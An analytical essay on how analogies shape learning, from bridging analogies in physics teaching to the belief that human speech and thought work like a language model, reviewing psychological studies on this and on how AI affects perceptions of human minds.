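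*Bridging analogies* use intermediate cases to connect a situation students understand to one they don't. Clement's lesson starts with a hand on a spring, the anchor. The class then discusses a book on a foam pad, a book on a thin flexible board and finally a book on a table. Each case is similar enough to the one before it for students to accept the comparison, and the teacher asks questions instead of announcing the answer. The main difficulty is alignment, since the students understand springs but won't match the table with one.

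Brown and Clement (1987) tested a written version of the chain of bridging cases. Of 21 high school students who had not studied physics, 14 said that the table does not exert an upward force. The researchers divided these 14 into two matched groups, and each student thought aloud while working through an explanation. One group read the bridging cases, and the other read a more standard explanation that taught by example. The bridging group did significantly better on the original problem and on new ones, and found its explanation easier to understand and believe.

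Clement describes an experiment that seems to be the one Brown published in 1992. The other group's text came from a well-regarded physics textbook and gave many concrete examples of Newton's third law after stating it. The number of examples therefore mattered less than whether students could reason from one to the next. The experiment had only 14 students, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

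Full classroom lessons produced larger effects. The lesson on the table raised scores over one standard deviation more than ordinary teaching did. If the improvements follow a bell curve, the average student in the bridging class improved more than about five out of six students in the comparison class. Lessons on other mechanics topics also produced large gains.

These lessons contained more than bridging analogies. In one demonstration, the teacher reflected a beam of light off a mirror lying flat on a desk and onto a wall. The spot on the wall moved down when someone stood on the desk, so even a solid desk must bend. The lesson also presented a microscopic model of solid objects. Clement reports that some students changed their minds after each part of the lesson, and he concludes that each technique helped somebody. We can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from the analogies.

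### Which kind of help works

Teachers can try to prevent false inferences in at least four ways, which affect different stages of analogical transfer. They can give a general warning that the analogy is imperfect, point out a particular disanalogy, provide a second source to reason from, or guide people through the correspondences in a comparison.

| Intervention | Stage it mainly affects | Evidence on wrong inferences | Evidence on useful inferences |
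|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Evaluation | Medical students went wrong despite warnings, but there was no control group | Not tested |
| Named disanalogy | Evaluation | Fewer errors of one kind when children also knew how the target works; some errors survive in classrooms | Unclear |
| Second source | Retrieval and alignment | Little direct evidence | Better learning if the sources complement each other, no gain if they are similar |
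| Guided comparison | Alignment | Bridging corrected a mistaken belief about tables | Better answers on new problems as well |

The evidence is strongest for guided comparison, though most of it concerns learning in general rather than preventing wrong inferences. Gentner reports that Jee and Anggoro found in 2019 that guiding comparisons and highlighting what corresponds to what helped third-graders understand day and night. Yuan and colleagues found in 2021 that aligning physical models of numbers with the numbers themselves improved four- to six-year-olds' understanding of place value. But Gentner, Levine and colleagues point out that alignment also invites people to project inferences. A good alignment could therefore, in principle, increase false inferences as well as true ones.

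A warning or a named disanalogy comes after the learner has already made the match. It may also be easy to forget, since people can remember an analogy's conclusions but forget the analogy itself, as many of Blanchette and Dunbar's students did. People who forget an analogy will probably also forget any caveat attached to it. This could explain why the medical students kept the core of the analogy and dropped the qualifications, though nobody has shown that it does.

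A second source avoids this weakness by giving people an alternative explanation to remember. Spiro and his colleagues suggest replacing the saggy balloon with a comparison between a failing heart and a dying car battery. A student who remembers the battery can still explain heart failure as a loss of power, even after forgetting why the balloon was wrong. But the battery is also an analogy and will suggest false conclusions of its own, such as that a doctor can simply recharge the heart.

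It is harder to tell whether the interventions also reduce useful inferences. People who become too cautious to draw any conclusions will make no wrong ones, so fewer errors are an improvement only if people still draw the useful inferences. A better experiment would teach everyone the same analogy, tell half of them its limits, and count both useful and wrong inferences some weeks later. The studies by Zook and his co-workers come closest to this, but their main findings concern errors.

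Analogies have drawbacks even when nobody draws a false inference. In four experiments, Donnelly and McDaniel's *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* compared people who learned concepts from a literal explanation with people who learned them through an analogy. The analogy group did better on questions that required inference but worse on questions about basic details. In a follow-up, *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* (1996), highlighting the key words removed the disadvantage on details, while adding diagrams made no difference. Elaborative interrogation, in which readers answer questions about why facts are true, improved both kinds of learning with or without an analogy. Teachers worried about false inferences may therefore be able to get some of the same benefit from this technique alone.

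An analogy may also lead people to overestimate how well they understand something, which would weaken the evaluation stage. The experiment in *When Analogies Harm* measured how well students' judgments of their understanding of several science texts matched their test scores. Analogies led to poor judgments among students who did not judge their understanding by whether they had grasped the situation the text described. These students most need a warning about analogies, but they are also the least likely to think it applies to them.

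### Beliefs that people already hold

Zook's students picked up the wrong idea along with the analogy, whereas the students who thought that a table can't push had believed it before any lesson. Zook's results may not apply to students who already have their own explanation, because they can ignore or reinterpret evidence that conflicts with it. Clement cites Chinn and Brewer, who catalogued many ways in which students do this.

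In a 1987 physics experiment that Clement reviews, Johsua and Dupin taught students who thought that a light bulb uses up electric current. Measurements showing the same current on both sides of the bulb changed few minds. When the class discussed an analogy with a train on a circular track, a significant number accepted that the current stays constant. All the carriages move at the same speed everywhere on the track, so the analogy explains the measurements that students had found easy to dismiss.

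Direct correction can also work. A 1993 review by Guzzetti and colleagues found that texts that describe a common misconception and refute it have a positive effect overall. Spiro and his colleagues' doubts about warnings therefore seem too general, but a refutation goes beyond a warning by giving the correct account, much as Zook and Di Vesta's most successful lessons did.

Dreyfus and colleagues found that successful students enjoyed having their ideas contradicted, but unsuccessful students came to dislike it and tried to avoid it. Misconceptions can also return after a lesson. In a 2005 study, Tsai and Chang taught ninth-graders about the seasons. One group first explained their own ideas and then saw evidence against them, while the other was taught in the usual way. The groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but the second group's scores fell on later tests as the old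 misconceptions re-emerged. Two methods can therefore produce similar scores at the end of a lesson even when only one has changed what students believe.

The successful lessons also had advantages that are rare outside school. The question had an agreed answer, students had reason to trust the teacher, and the class could examine the target together. Anyone who doubted that a desk bends could watch the spot of light move down the wall. It is much harder to think of a demonstration that would settle whether people produce sentences the way a language model does.

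## Language models as a source for understanding human minds

Some people have concluded that human speech works like a language model. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" to argue that these programs have little bearing on what human minds do. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u." Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay by Arturo Nereu, who has read over 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. They still shape his decisions, but he can't say which idea came from which book. He sees a parallel with how language models work.

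Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, holds a version of this view as a scientific theory. He told a reader of his newsletter that "human language is also an LLM" and that it exists alongside a feeling, "animal" intelligence.

### Capraro's argument

Capraro suspects that more people will come to think this way, and for a bad reason. The argument has six steps:

1. For most of history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost entirely from people, so we treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind.
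2. Language models now produce language that resembles ours.
3. People therefore align the two, and what they align them on is fluent language.
4. They then carry over what they know about the model (prediction, recombination, pattern completion) to human speech, and from speech to thought in general.
5. But two systems can produce similar language in different ways.
6. So similar language is not enough to show that human thought works like a language model.

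The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third and fourth are predictions about psychology that nobody had tested directly when Capraro wrote. The fifth is a point of logic, which Nautilus illustrates with clocks. Someone who knew nothing about how clocks work inside could compare a digital clock with an analogue one at any hour and find that the display predicts the position of the hands. They would find a mismatch only if they thought to listen for ticking.

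Capraro describes a second route to the belief, through vocabulary. People hear "hallucination", "training data" and "prompting" every day and may start to use these words about themselves. This is weaker than analogical transfer, because a tired person who says "my context window is full" may have no theory of memory, just as someone can say that current "flows" without reasoning about pipes. Counting such phrases would not show how many people have drawn the inference.

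### Neighbouring beliefs

LLMorphism is a special case of *mechanomorphism*, a word that dates back to 1948 and means interpreting people in terms of machines, such as clocks, engines or robots. Anthropomorphism is the reverse, and the same user could do both, thinking that the chatbot has feelings and that human conversation is mostly prediction.

Computationalism is the thesis that thinking is a form of information processing. In its classic version, the mind manipulates symbols according to formal rules, which is very different from learning patterns from large amounts of text. Dehumanisation denies people their humanity, often with contempt or moral exclusion. Someone can, without thinking less of anyone, hold the LLMorphic belief that all human minds, including their own, work like language models.

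Predictive processing is the theory hardest to distinguish from LLMorphism. It holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Capraro points out that many versions give the body and action a central place, and that the theory does not imply that understanding is text generation. Still, a person who says "my brain is just a prediction machine" might mean either idea without knowing which.

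### The analogy in predicates

In Gentner's notation, someone with a simple idea of the source might know two things about a language model:

PRODUCES(model, sentences)

CAUSE[PREDICTS(model, next word), PRODUCES(model, sentences)]

About the target they know only PRODUCES(person, sentences). This matches the first statement, so the model corresponds to the person. The match belongs to a causal system in the source, and copying the rest of the system gives a candidate inference:

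CAUSE[PREDICTS(person, next word), PRODUCES(person, sentences)]

Kepler's conjecture about the moon has the same form, and this inference also meets the conditions for carrying a relation over.

Systematicity predicts that some people should be more likely than others to infer that human minds work like language models. Someone who knows only that chatbots write well has no causal explanation to transfer to people, while someone who has heard that chatbots "just predict the next word" has a simple one. An expert knows many more relations, some of which have no obvious match in people. A little technical knowledge could therefore encourage the belief more than either none or a lot. Capraro leaves open whether exposure to language models or technical understanding will matter more.

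Systematicity also predicts which facts people will not transfer. The fact that a company sells access to the model does not explain the model's sentences, so nobody should infer that companies sell access to people. But someone may also know that models invent references because an invented reference can look as plausible as a real one. That person can match a second effect, since people also say false things with confidence. One cause would then account for both fluent speech and confident error, which should make the analogy more attractive.

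This simple source is ambiguous because "predicts" can mean at least three things. It can refer to training, in which developers reward the model for good predictions, or to the finished model's output, which is a probability for each possible next token. It can also describe the computation that produces this output, as if the model looked up which word usually follows.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that the goal of training doesn't describe what training produces. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people solving an arithmetic problem aren't thinking about reproduction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents quantities such as the position in the line as spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating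 the spirals, rather than using a table of which token usually follows which.

The candidate inference is therefore three separate claims: people learn to speak by predicting, they speak by choosing likely continuations, and their brains compute the way a model does. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A person who pictures the model as a lookup table will carry that mistake over to people, just as students with wrong ideas about water carried theirs over to electric current.

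### Reasoning from an effect to its cause

In the LLMorphic inference, the effect is known to occur in the target, because people talk. The cause is in question, and the strength of the inference depends on what else could have produced the effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that prediction drives human speech, and that prediction, if it does, has an 80% chance of yielding fluent sentences. If nothing else could yield them, hearing one fluent person would settle the matter. Now add a second cause that everyone accepts people have, such as knowing something and wanting to tell somebody, and give it the same 80% chance, acting independently. With both causes, the chance of fluent speech is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. With the second cause alone, it is 0.8. After hearing fluent speech, the probability that prediction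 is at work should be

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) ≈ 0.55

It was 0.5 before, so hearing the person talk has barely changed it. The differences to look for are therefore those that give people another way to produce sentences, or that take away something a model needs for prediction to work.

### Earlier machines as models of the mind

People have often explained the mind by comparing it to new devices. In *Metaphors of Memory*, Douwe Draaisma (2000) traces the comparisons used in theories of memory, from wax tablets and books to photography, computers and the hologram. In 1925 Sigmund Freud compared the mind to the Mystic Writing-Pad, a toy with a transparent sheet over a slab of wax. Lifting the sheet clears the writing, but the wax keeps a trace of it. Freud concluded that one system in the mind receives perceptions and another stores them.

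The pad can't bring back writing once the sheet has been lifted, whereas memory can. Freud thought this difference didn't matter, and by the rule for weighing disanalogies he was right, because a pad that could restore its writing would still have one layer for receiving and another for storing. But a good fit with the pad was no evidence that the mind has two such layers. He also thought psychologists have to keep changing their comparisons, because none stays useful for long.

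*Mind as Computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) explains more specifically how a machine becomes a theory. Scientists who use a tool every day start to see their subject in its terms, and their colleagues accept the idea once they use the tool too. For example, after psychologists adopted statistical tests, some began around 1955 to describe hearing a faint sound as a statistical test. Analogies from tools can produce good science. This one led psychologists to count two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, which earlier studies of perception had not done.

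The computer also became a model of the mind. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein) describes how Simon, later a founder of artificial intelligence, learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954 and within months was thinking of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Most psychologists resisted the idea. In the mid-1960s, the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran for about 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance. The idea spread only when personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s.

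Simon agreed with much of this history but denied that "mind as computer" was a metaphor. He regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory, to be judged like a set of equations in physics. He also said that the computer helped only people who were already wondering how to describe human information processing. But he admitted that he drew one inference directly from the computer. Because computers did one thing at a time, he found it "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings", and he built this into a program that simulated learning.

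Ordinary users made similar comparisons. Sherry Turkle's *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?* calls computers "objects to think with". Turkle (2004) quotes a sixth-grader named Deborah, who said that when you program a computer, "you come to see yourself differently".

These precedents make Capraro's third and fourth steps more plausible, although they are selected cases and don't show how many people ever held such beliefs. They also show influence running from people to machines and back. In the 1790s the engineer Gaspard de Prony had 70 or 80 unskilled workers calculate mathematical tables by simple sums. Charles Babbage designed machines to replace such workers, and Simon eventually modelled people on computers.

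Language models are partly products of the human minds they might help explain. Richard Lewis, a cognitive scientist at the University of Michigan, says in Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that many of the core ideas behind the models came from cognitive science. People also wrote most of the text that the models learn from. Because developers trained them to match human language, the models' writing would resemble ours even if they worked differently inside.

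### The case that the analogy is partly sound

People learn from statistical patterns. In the mid-1990s Jenny Saffran played eight-month-old babies an unbroken stream of made-up words. The only clue to where one word ended was that some syllables followed each other more often than others, and the babies picked out the words after a few minutes. Nautilus reports that more than a thousand studies have since found such learning at all ages, with tones and visual symbols as well as speech. But these experiments use small sets of made-up material and usually test people immediately afterwards, so they don't show that this is the main way people learn a language.

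People also predict upcoming words as they listen and read, and they take longer over unlikely ones. Capraro cites two studies, by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues in 2021 and Ariel Goldstein and colleagues in 2022, in which next-word prediction partly accounted for the brain's responses to language. Both used models that are now several generations old.

In newer work, Lewis studies how a model retrieves earlier words as it processes a sentence. These retrieval patterns predict how long readers look at each word, although nobody trained the model to do this. This match is better evidence than similar output because it concerns a step in the process. His colleague Chandra Sripada finds that models, like people, have both a fast, automatic way of processing and a slower one that draws on context. Sripada plans to compare the models' patterns with brain scans.

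But the match with human reading has not kept improving. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen found that until about 2022, models that predicted words better also matched reading times better. The trend reversed with larger models. A sentence can be hard for people because it overloads their working memory, and the larger models, which have no such limit, underestimate the difficulty. Oh and Linzen's result concerns the models' predictions and Lewis's concerns their internal retrieval, so both may be right. Together they suggest that models can share one step with people while becoming less like them overall.

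The language model Centaur shows how much output alone can mislead. Its developers tuned it on more than 10 million human answers from 160 psychology studies, and it could then predict answers in new experiments. Yet it rated cutting off an old man's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him.

Barenholtz's main argument is that because models learn to talk from text alone, the text must contain everything needed to generate more of it, and that it would be very surprising if people used some other mechanism. He adds that human speech unfolds step by step, and that people work harder to understand words that are less predictable. When a reader objected that models need far more training data, he replied that how a system arrives at its parameters may be beside the point.

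The data gap is a more serious problem for Barenholtz's argument. According to Nautilus, a typical 12-year-old has heard at most 100 million words, while a mainstream model trains on trillions, more than ten thousand times as many. If prediction is enough to learn language only with trillions of words, its success in models is weak evidence about children. Barenholtz expects better-designed training to shrink the gap, and his argument would be much stronger if a model learned to talk from as many words as a child hears. Even then, the model would show one way children could learn to talk, without establishing that they learn that way.

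### Seven claimed differences

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide judgement into seven stages and argue that people and language models differ at every one. Some of their claims have held up better than others.

| Stage | Claimed difference | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from their senses and a social situation, models from text | Narrower, since many models accept images and sound, but they do not explore the world with a body |
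| Parsing | People take in a scene, models cut text into tokens | True of the input, but it doesn't settle what happens next |
| Experience | People have a personal past and early intuitions about objects and minds | Still largely true of a personal past |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals direct human thought, and models have none of their own | Disputed, because people disagree about what counts as having a goal |
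| Causality | People reason with causes, models with correlations | Largely overtaken |
| Metacognition | People notice doubt and can withhold judgement, models must answer | Overtaken in behaviour, since models can decline, but disputed for what happens inside |
| Value | People have something at stake in their judgements | Still true |

Part of their case is mathematical. They describe a model's word-by-word writing as a random walk, where P gives the probabilities of the next word after the words so far:

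wₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | w₁, …, wₜ)

The formula for next-word probabilities fits anything that produces words in sequence. After the first half of a friend's sentence, for example, some endings are more likely than others. The formula doesn't specify what computes the probabilities, which might be a lookup table or careful reasoning, so it doesn't show that the process never evaluates anything and only moves on to the next word. A better way to contrast the friend with a language model is by what the distribution depends on. For the friend, it depends on the preceding words and also on what they can see, what they want and what happened to them yesterday.

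Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal questions, and take this as strong evidence that models lack causal understanding. The best systems of late 2026 carry out long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming and correct many of their own mistakes. If failures count as evidence that models cannot reason, these successes must count as evidence that they can. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that people also fail predictably on certain tasks, and nobody concludes that people don't think. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar reply to a 2025 paper that concluded that reasoning models don't think because they failed on larger versions of logic puzzles.

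Quattrociocchi and colleagues fall back on the claim that the problem persists even when a model's answers are accurate. This claim is about what goes on inside the model, so accurate answers can't refute it, for the same reason that fluent sentences can't establish LLMorphism.

Progress in language models' reasoning gives LLMorphism only limited support. When models reasoned badly, anyone could object that a process like theirs was not enough to explain human reasoning. That objection is now much weaker, but this doesn't show that people reason as models do. The models that reason best also had extra training for it, so "prediction alone" is a poor description of how they came to reason well.

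### Thought without language

The best evidence against extending the analogy from speech to thought comes from studies of people, so new models don't make it outdated. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using the language to do things in the world. Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but does not respond reliably when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or work out what someone else is thinking.

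People with global aphasia, a severe loss of language that usually follows a stroke, provide a more direct test. Some have only a few words left but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. The rule for disanalogies can be applied here by considering a language model that had lost its language but could still play chess. We would not conclude that it played by generating text, so the inference that human thought in general is text generation fails. The inference about speech is unaffected.

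*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain mechanisms for language and thought in adults do not show that the two develop separately in children. This is fair, and language may well shape how a child learns to think. But the objection does not explain how some people with aphasia can still play chess if thinking is simply producing language.

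Mahowald and colleagues also judged the models' functional competence to be patchy, and Capraro relies on this when contrasting models with people. That judgement is now mostly out of date as a description of what models can do. Lin credits current models with substantial understanding in limited domains, including generalisation and multi-step reasoning, but finds that they still lack a body, continual learning and a stable internal state.

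There is also evidence against the narrower inference about speech. Human languages share certain limits, and linguists can invent "impossible" languages that break them. *The Quo Vadis* examined whether language models can tell possible languages from impossible ones, and *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that they fail to. A learner without human limits may therefore learn fluent English in a way that no child does.

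### Body, development and accountability

The table applies the rule to two conclusions people might draw. Each entry is based on a hypothetical model that resembles people in the respect named.

| Difference | "People speak by predicting words" | "All human thought is text prediction" |
|---|---|---|
| People have brains, models run on chips | Untouched | Untouched |
| People have bodies, needs and things to report | Weakened | Weakened |
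| Children hear far fewer words | Weakened | Weakened |
| People have a small working memory | Weakened | Weakened |
| Some people think well after losing language | Untouched | Blocked |
| People answer for what they say | Untouched | Untouched |

Having a body gives people reasons to speak that a language model lacks. Someone who says "I'm cold" is usually reporting a sensation, and a model has no counterpart to it. IAI's *LLMs show language does not describe reality* explains Barenholtz's argument that contact with the world can't be a basic requirement for language, since models talk coherently without it. He may be right, but such contact could still cause most of what a particular person says. In Capraro's medical example, the practical risk is that a doctor who thinks of patients as producers of text might miss that one who speaks fluently is visibly getting worse.

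Development raises questions about data and about what learners are doing. One of Barenholtz's readers, with long experience of language learning, said that a learner tries to work out what the speaker means rather than guess the next word. The question is unsettled, but Barenholtz thinks people do both, since listeners keep forming expectations and finding out whether they were right.

Memory is easier to compare between language models and people, because older models had very little of it. Mahowald and colleagues reproduce gibberish from a model trained on *Moby Dick* that worked with three words at a time. People can barely remember a twenty-word sentence long enough to write it down, so if they predict upcoming words, they must do it from the meaning of what came before, not the exact words. Consistent with this, speakers say "um" more often before rare words such as "erudite", apparently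 because they started the sentence before working out how it would end. A model could learn where to put an "um" by copying the pattern, without having the difficulty that seems to cause it in people.

Accountability is another kind of difference between people and chatbots. If a man promises to repay a loan and doesn't, he owes the money whether the promise came from prediction, deliberation or habit. We blame him because he can recognise an obligation and respond to reasons. Capraro accepts that a mechanical explanation of behaviour is compatible with responsibility, but worries that people will treat the explanation as a replacement for responsibility. The difference in accountability therefore blocks the conclusion that people are no more answerable for their words than a chatbot is, but it doesn't affect the two conclusions in the table.

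### Is it a bias?

Capraro defines the belief as biased, which seems to decide the question in advance. *Deflating Deflationism* defines a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from the norms of rational judgement. On that definition, bias lies in how someone reaches a belief, so a biased person can happen to be right.

Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. In his account, the bias begins when people inflate these partial similarities into a general theory of the mind, or treat similar language as sufficient evidence for one. That criticism holds even if human speech turns out to involve a great deal of prediction. It doesn't apply to Barenholtz, who offers other evidence and limits his claim to language, or to psychologists who use models as test cases for theories of thought. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*,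 treats this use as a continuation of Simon's work that needs careful checking against human data.

The definition, however, covers only the belief that human cognition works like a language model. Capraro proposes a questionnaire to measure this belief. Possible topics include whether speech is next-word prediction, whether creativity is recombination, and whether our explanations of our own behaviour are stories we make up afterwards. All of these ideas have some basis in research. A person might agree with the last one after reading Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 work on how little people know about the causes of their own judgements. That agreement would show neither a bias nor any influence from language models.

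People can also make the opposite mistake of insisting, without weighing the evidence, that human thought can't resemble a model's in any way because people are special. Giving the belief a neutral name, and using "bias" only for one way of arriving at it, would avoid the problem.

An experiment could test for the bias. Researchers would show all participants the same fluent conversation with a program, telling half that the program predicts one word at a time and the other half that it first plans a message and then puts it into words. If each group then said that human speech works like the program it had heard about, the two groups would be drawing opposite conclusions from identical output. At most one group could be right about the main way people speak, and neither would have good grounds for its conclusion.

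## Experiments on AI, views of human minds and pointing out differences

When Capraro introduced the term LLMorphism in 2026, he acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Nobody seems to have published a direct test by early December 2026. However, psychologists have studied whether contact with AI changes how people rate human minds, and whether a short message about language models changes what people believe about the models.

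Capraro also argues that LLMorphism should weaken when people attend to salient differences between themselves and language models, so pointing out these differences may make people less likely to see themselves as language models. Structure-mapping theory supports this claim only for differences that bear on the inference from language models to human minds.

### People's own minds and other people's

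In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel), and how unique these qualities are to humans. After seeing responses from a language model, participants rated their own agency and experience higher than before, but considered both qualities less unique to humans. Jacobs's 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, includes the same finding among eleven experiments on how people attribute minds to AI.

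The drop in uniqueness could be a by-product of anthropomorphism, since someone who decides that a chatbot can plan will think planning less uniquely human, even if their idea of how people plan stays the same. The rise in self-ratings counts against the fear that people will come to see themselves as having less of a mind, although a person could rate their own agency highly and still believe that it works by prediction. People may also answer differently the second time because the first round made them think about the questions. A control group that rated themselves twice without seeing a language model in between would show how much this matters.

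Other research suggests that people may respond to AI by stressing what sets them apart from it. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) cites two papers, including Santoro and Monin (2023), for the idea that people treat the qualities AI doesn't share, such as emotion, as more fundamental to being human. This would fit the research on alignable differences, which finds that comparing similar things makes people notice how they differ. If the pattern holds for language models, some people who compare themselves with a chatbot will then think more about feelings and less about prediction.

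### How a robot changes views of other people

Kim and McGill's own experiments found an effect in the opposite direction. They propose that when people see a machine as having more of a human mind, they see other people as having less of one. In each of five preregistered main studies, they varied how emotional or sociable a machine seemed.

In the first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue machine. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to support three changes that would make life worse for workers: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making warehouse staff wear tracking wristbands, though the difference for the wristbands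 was not significant on its own. The two groups did not differ in their desire for power or their general attitude to humanity, so the result doesn't seem to come from feeling threatened or disliking people.

The table summarises four of the five studies. Study 2 needs a separate explanation.

| Study | People | More emotional machine | Less emotional machine | Result (more against less emotional) |
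|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dances | The same robot does parkour | Support for worse working conditions: 3.04 against 2.64 out of 7 |
| 3 | 651 | A therapy program responds to feelings | A program diagnoses illness, or summarises survey answers | Dehumanisation of people: 3.12 against 2.92 and 2.86 out of 7 |
| 4 | 280 | An article describes AI as emotionally intelligent | An article says AI cannot really feel | Humanness of an average person: 77.76 against 83.43 out of 100 |
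| 5 | 331 | A virtual assistant adapts its tone to customers' feelings | The assistant summarises customers' details | Humanness of a human operator: 83.73 against 88.31 out of 100 |

In Studies 4 and 5, people also made choices with real consequences. Participants in Study 4 read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they might win in a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally intelligent AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In Study 5, participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer-service staff. About 37% of those who had read about the sensitive assistant donated it, compared with about 50% of the others.

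These effects are small, and most of the change was in the ratings of machines. In Study 4, the gap in rated humanness between people and AI was about 20 points narrower for participants who had read about emotional AI. About 14 of those points came from rating the AI higher and about 6 from rating people lower. Kim and McGill took their measurements right after the videos and texts, and they describe the change in attitudes as at least transient.

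Study 4 also had no group that read a neutral article, which is a problem for the blocking claim. One article stated a disanalogy, that AI's responses come from algorithms and lack real emotional understanding. Its readers rated human beings as more human than readers of the article praising emotional AI did. The praise may have lowered the ratings, the stated difference may have raised them, or both. Study 3 included a fairly neutral program, which summarised survey answers. The emotional program led to more dehumanisation than this one, so part of the effect in Study 4 probably comes from emotional AI making people seem less human.

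Study 3 also separates emotional from intellectual ability. The diagnosis program seemed more capable of thinking and planning than the survey program, but reading about it did not make people dehumanise others more. That makes these studies harder to use as evidence for LLMorphism, which concerns fluent language and prediction rather than displays of feeling. The therapy program was also the only one that talked with its users by text or voice, so conversation may have contributed to its effect. In Study 5, however, the assistant held conversations in both versions and only its sensitivity to feelings differed, which favours Kim and McGill's explanation.

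The results on how people see others and how they see themselves are compatible. Kim and McGill left open whether their effect extends to how people see themselves, and suggested that people may have a stronger motive to defend their own humanity than that of others. This would fit the higher self-ratings that Jacobs and colleagues found. People might then accept more readily that humans in general talk like language models than that they themselves do, and a questionnaire only about humans in general would not detect this difference.

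### When a difference reversed the effect

Study 2 is the closest test of the effect of a salient difference. Its 451 participants watched the robot dance or do parkour, as in the first study. Half then read only the ordinary description, while the other half also read a paragraph about the robot's exceptional vision, which extended to infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Everyone then rated people in general on eight statements, such as that a person would be superficial, or "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The table gives the average dehumanisation scores out of 7.

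| | Ordinary abilities | Abilities far beyond human |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing robot | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour robot | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Watching the robot dance made people dehumanise others more when its abilities were ordinary, and less when they were far beyond human ones. In a separate test with 308 people, the paragraph about vision did not change how much mind they attributed to the robot. It seems instead to have changed how people used the robot when judging human beings.

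Kim and McGill explain this with the inclusion/exclusion model of judgement. If an example that comes to mind seems typical and moderate, people include it in their idea of the category, and their judgement of the category moves toward it (*assimilation*). People who think about a politician involved in a scandal, for example, then trust politicians in general less. If the example seems extreme, people leave it out and use it as a standard of comparison, so their judgement moves away from it (*contrast*). In one study, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda and as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

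On this account, the dancing robot with ordinary abilities seemed close enough to a human to be included, but it still seemed much less human than a person, so including it lowered the average. A robot with X-ray vision was clearly something else, and people seemed more human beside it.

A salient difference did more than cancel the effect, which seems to support the blocking claim, but assimilation is a different process from structure-mapping. In Kim and McGill's account, people carry over a position on a scale of how human something seems, not a system of relations. An analogy would even suggest the opposite conclusion. If a person corresponds to the robot and the robot seems to have feelings, it follows by analogy that the person has feelings too.

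The two accounts also conflict on which differences should matter. X-ray vision has no bearing on whether people are cold or superficial, so by the rule for weighing disanalogies it should not change that conclusion. Under assimilation and contrast, any difference matters if it is large enough to put the machine in a separate category. Kim and McGill accordingly suggest that companies emphasise abilities that only machines have, or tell customers when they are about to deal with a person.

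That advice might not help with LLMorphism. Someone who learns that a language model can talk with a million people at once may feel that human beings are a different kind of thing, and so treat a call-centre worker more kindly, while still believing that the worker produces sentences by predicting the next word. Capraro stresses that dehumanisation and LLMorphism can occur without each other. Kim and McGill measured dehumanisation, and their scale had no item about how people produce speech or thought.

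### Telling people what a language model is

Other experiments tested messages about the technology. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of under five minutes with the same narrator, introduction and style. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions and said that talking to one is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

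In November 2024, 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of these videos or none. They then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Statistical analysis sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and bodily groups.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
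| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings, which run from 1 to 7, and the overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the video had mentioned. The viewers had therefore inferred more than the video told them, as structure-mapping theory would predict. Someone told that a program is like a close friend can infer many other things about it from what they know of friends.

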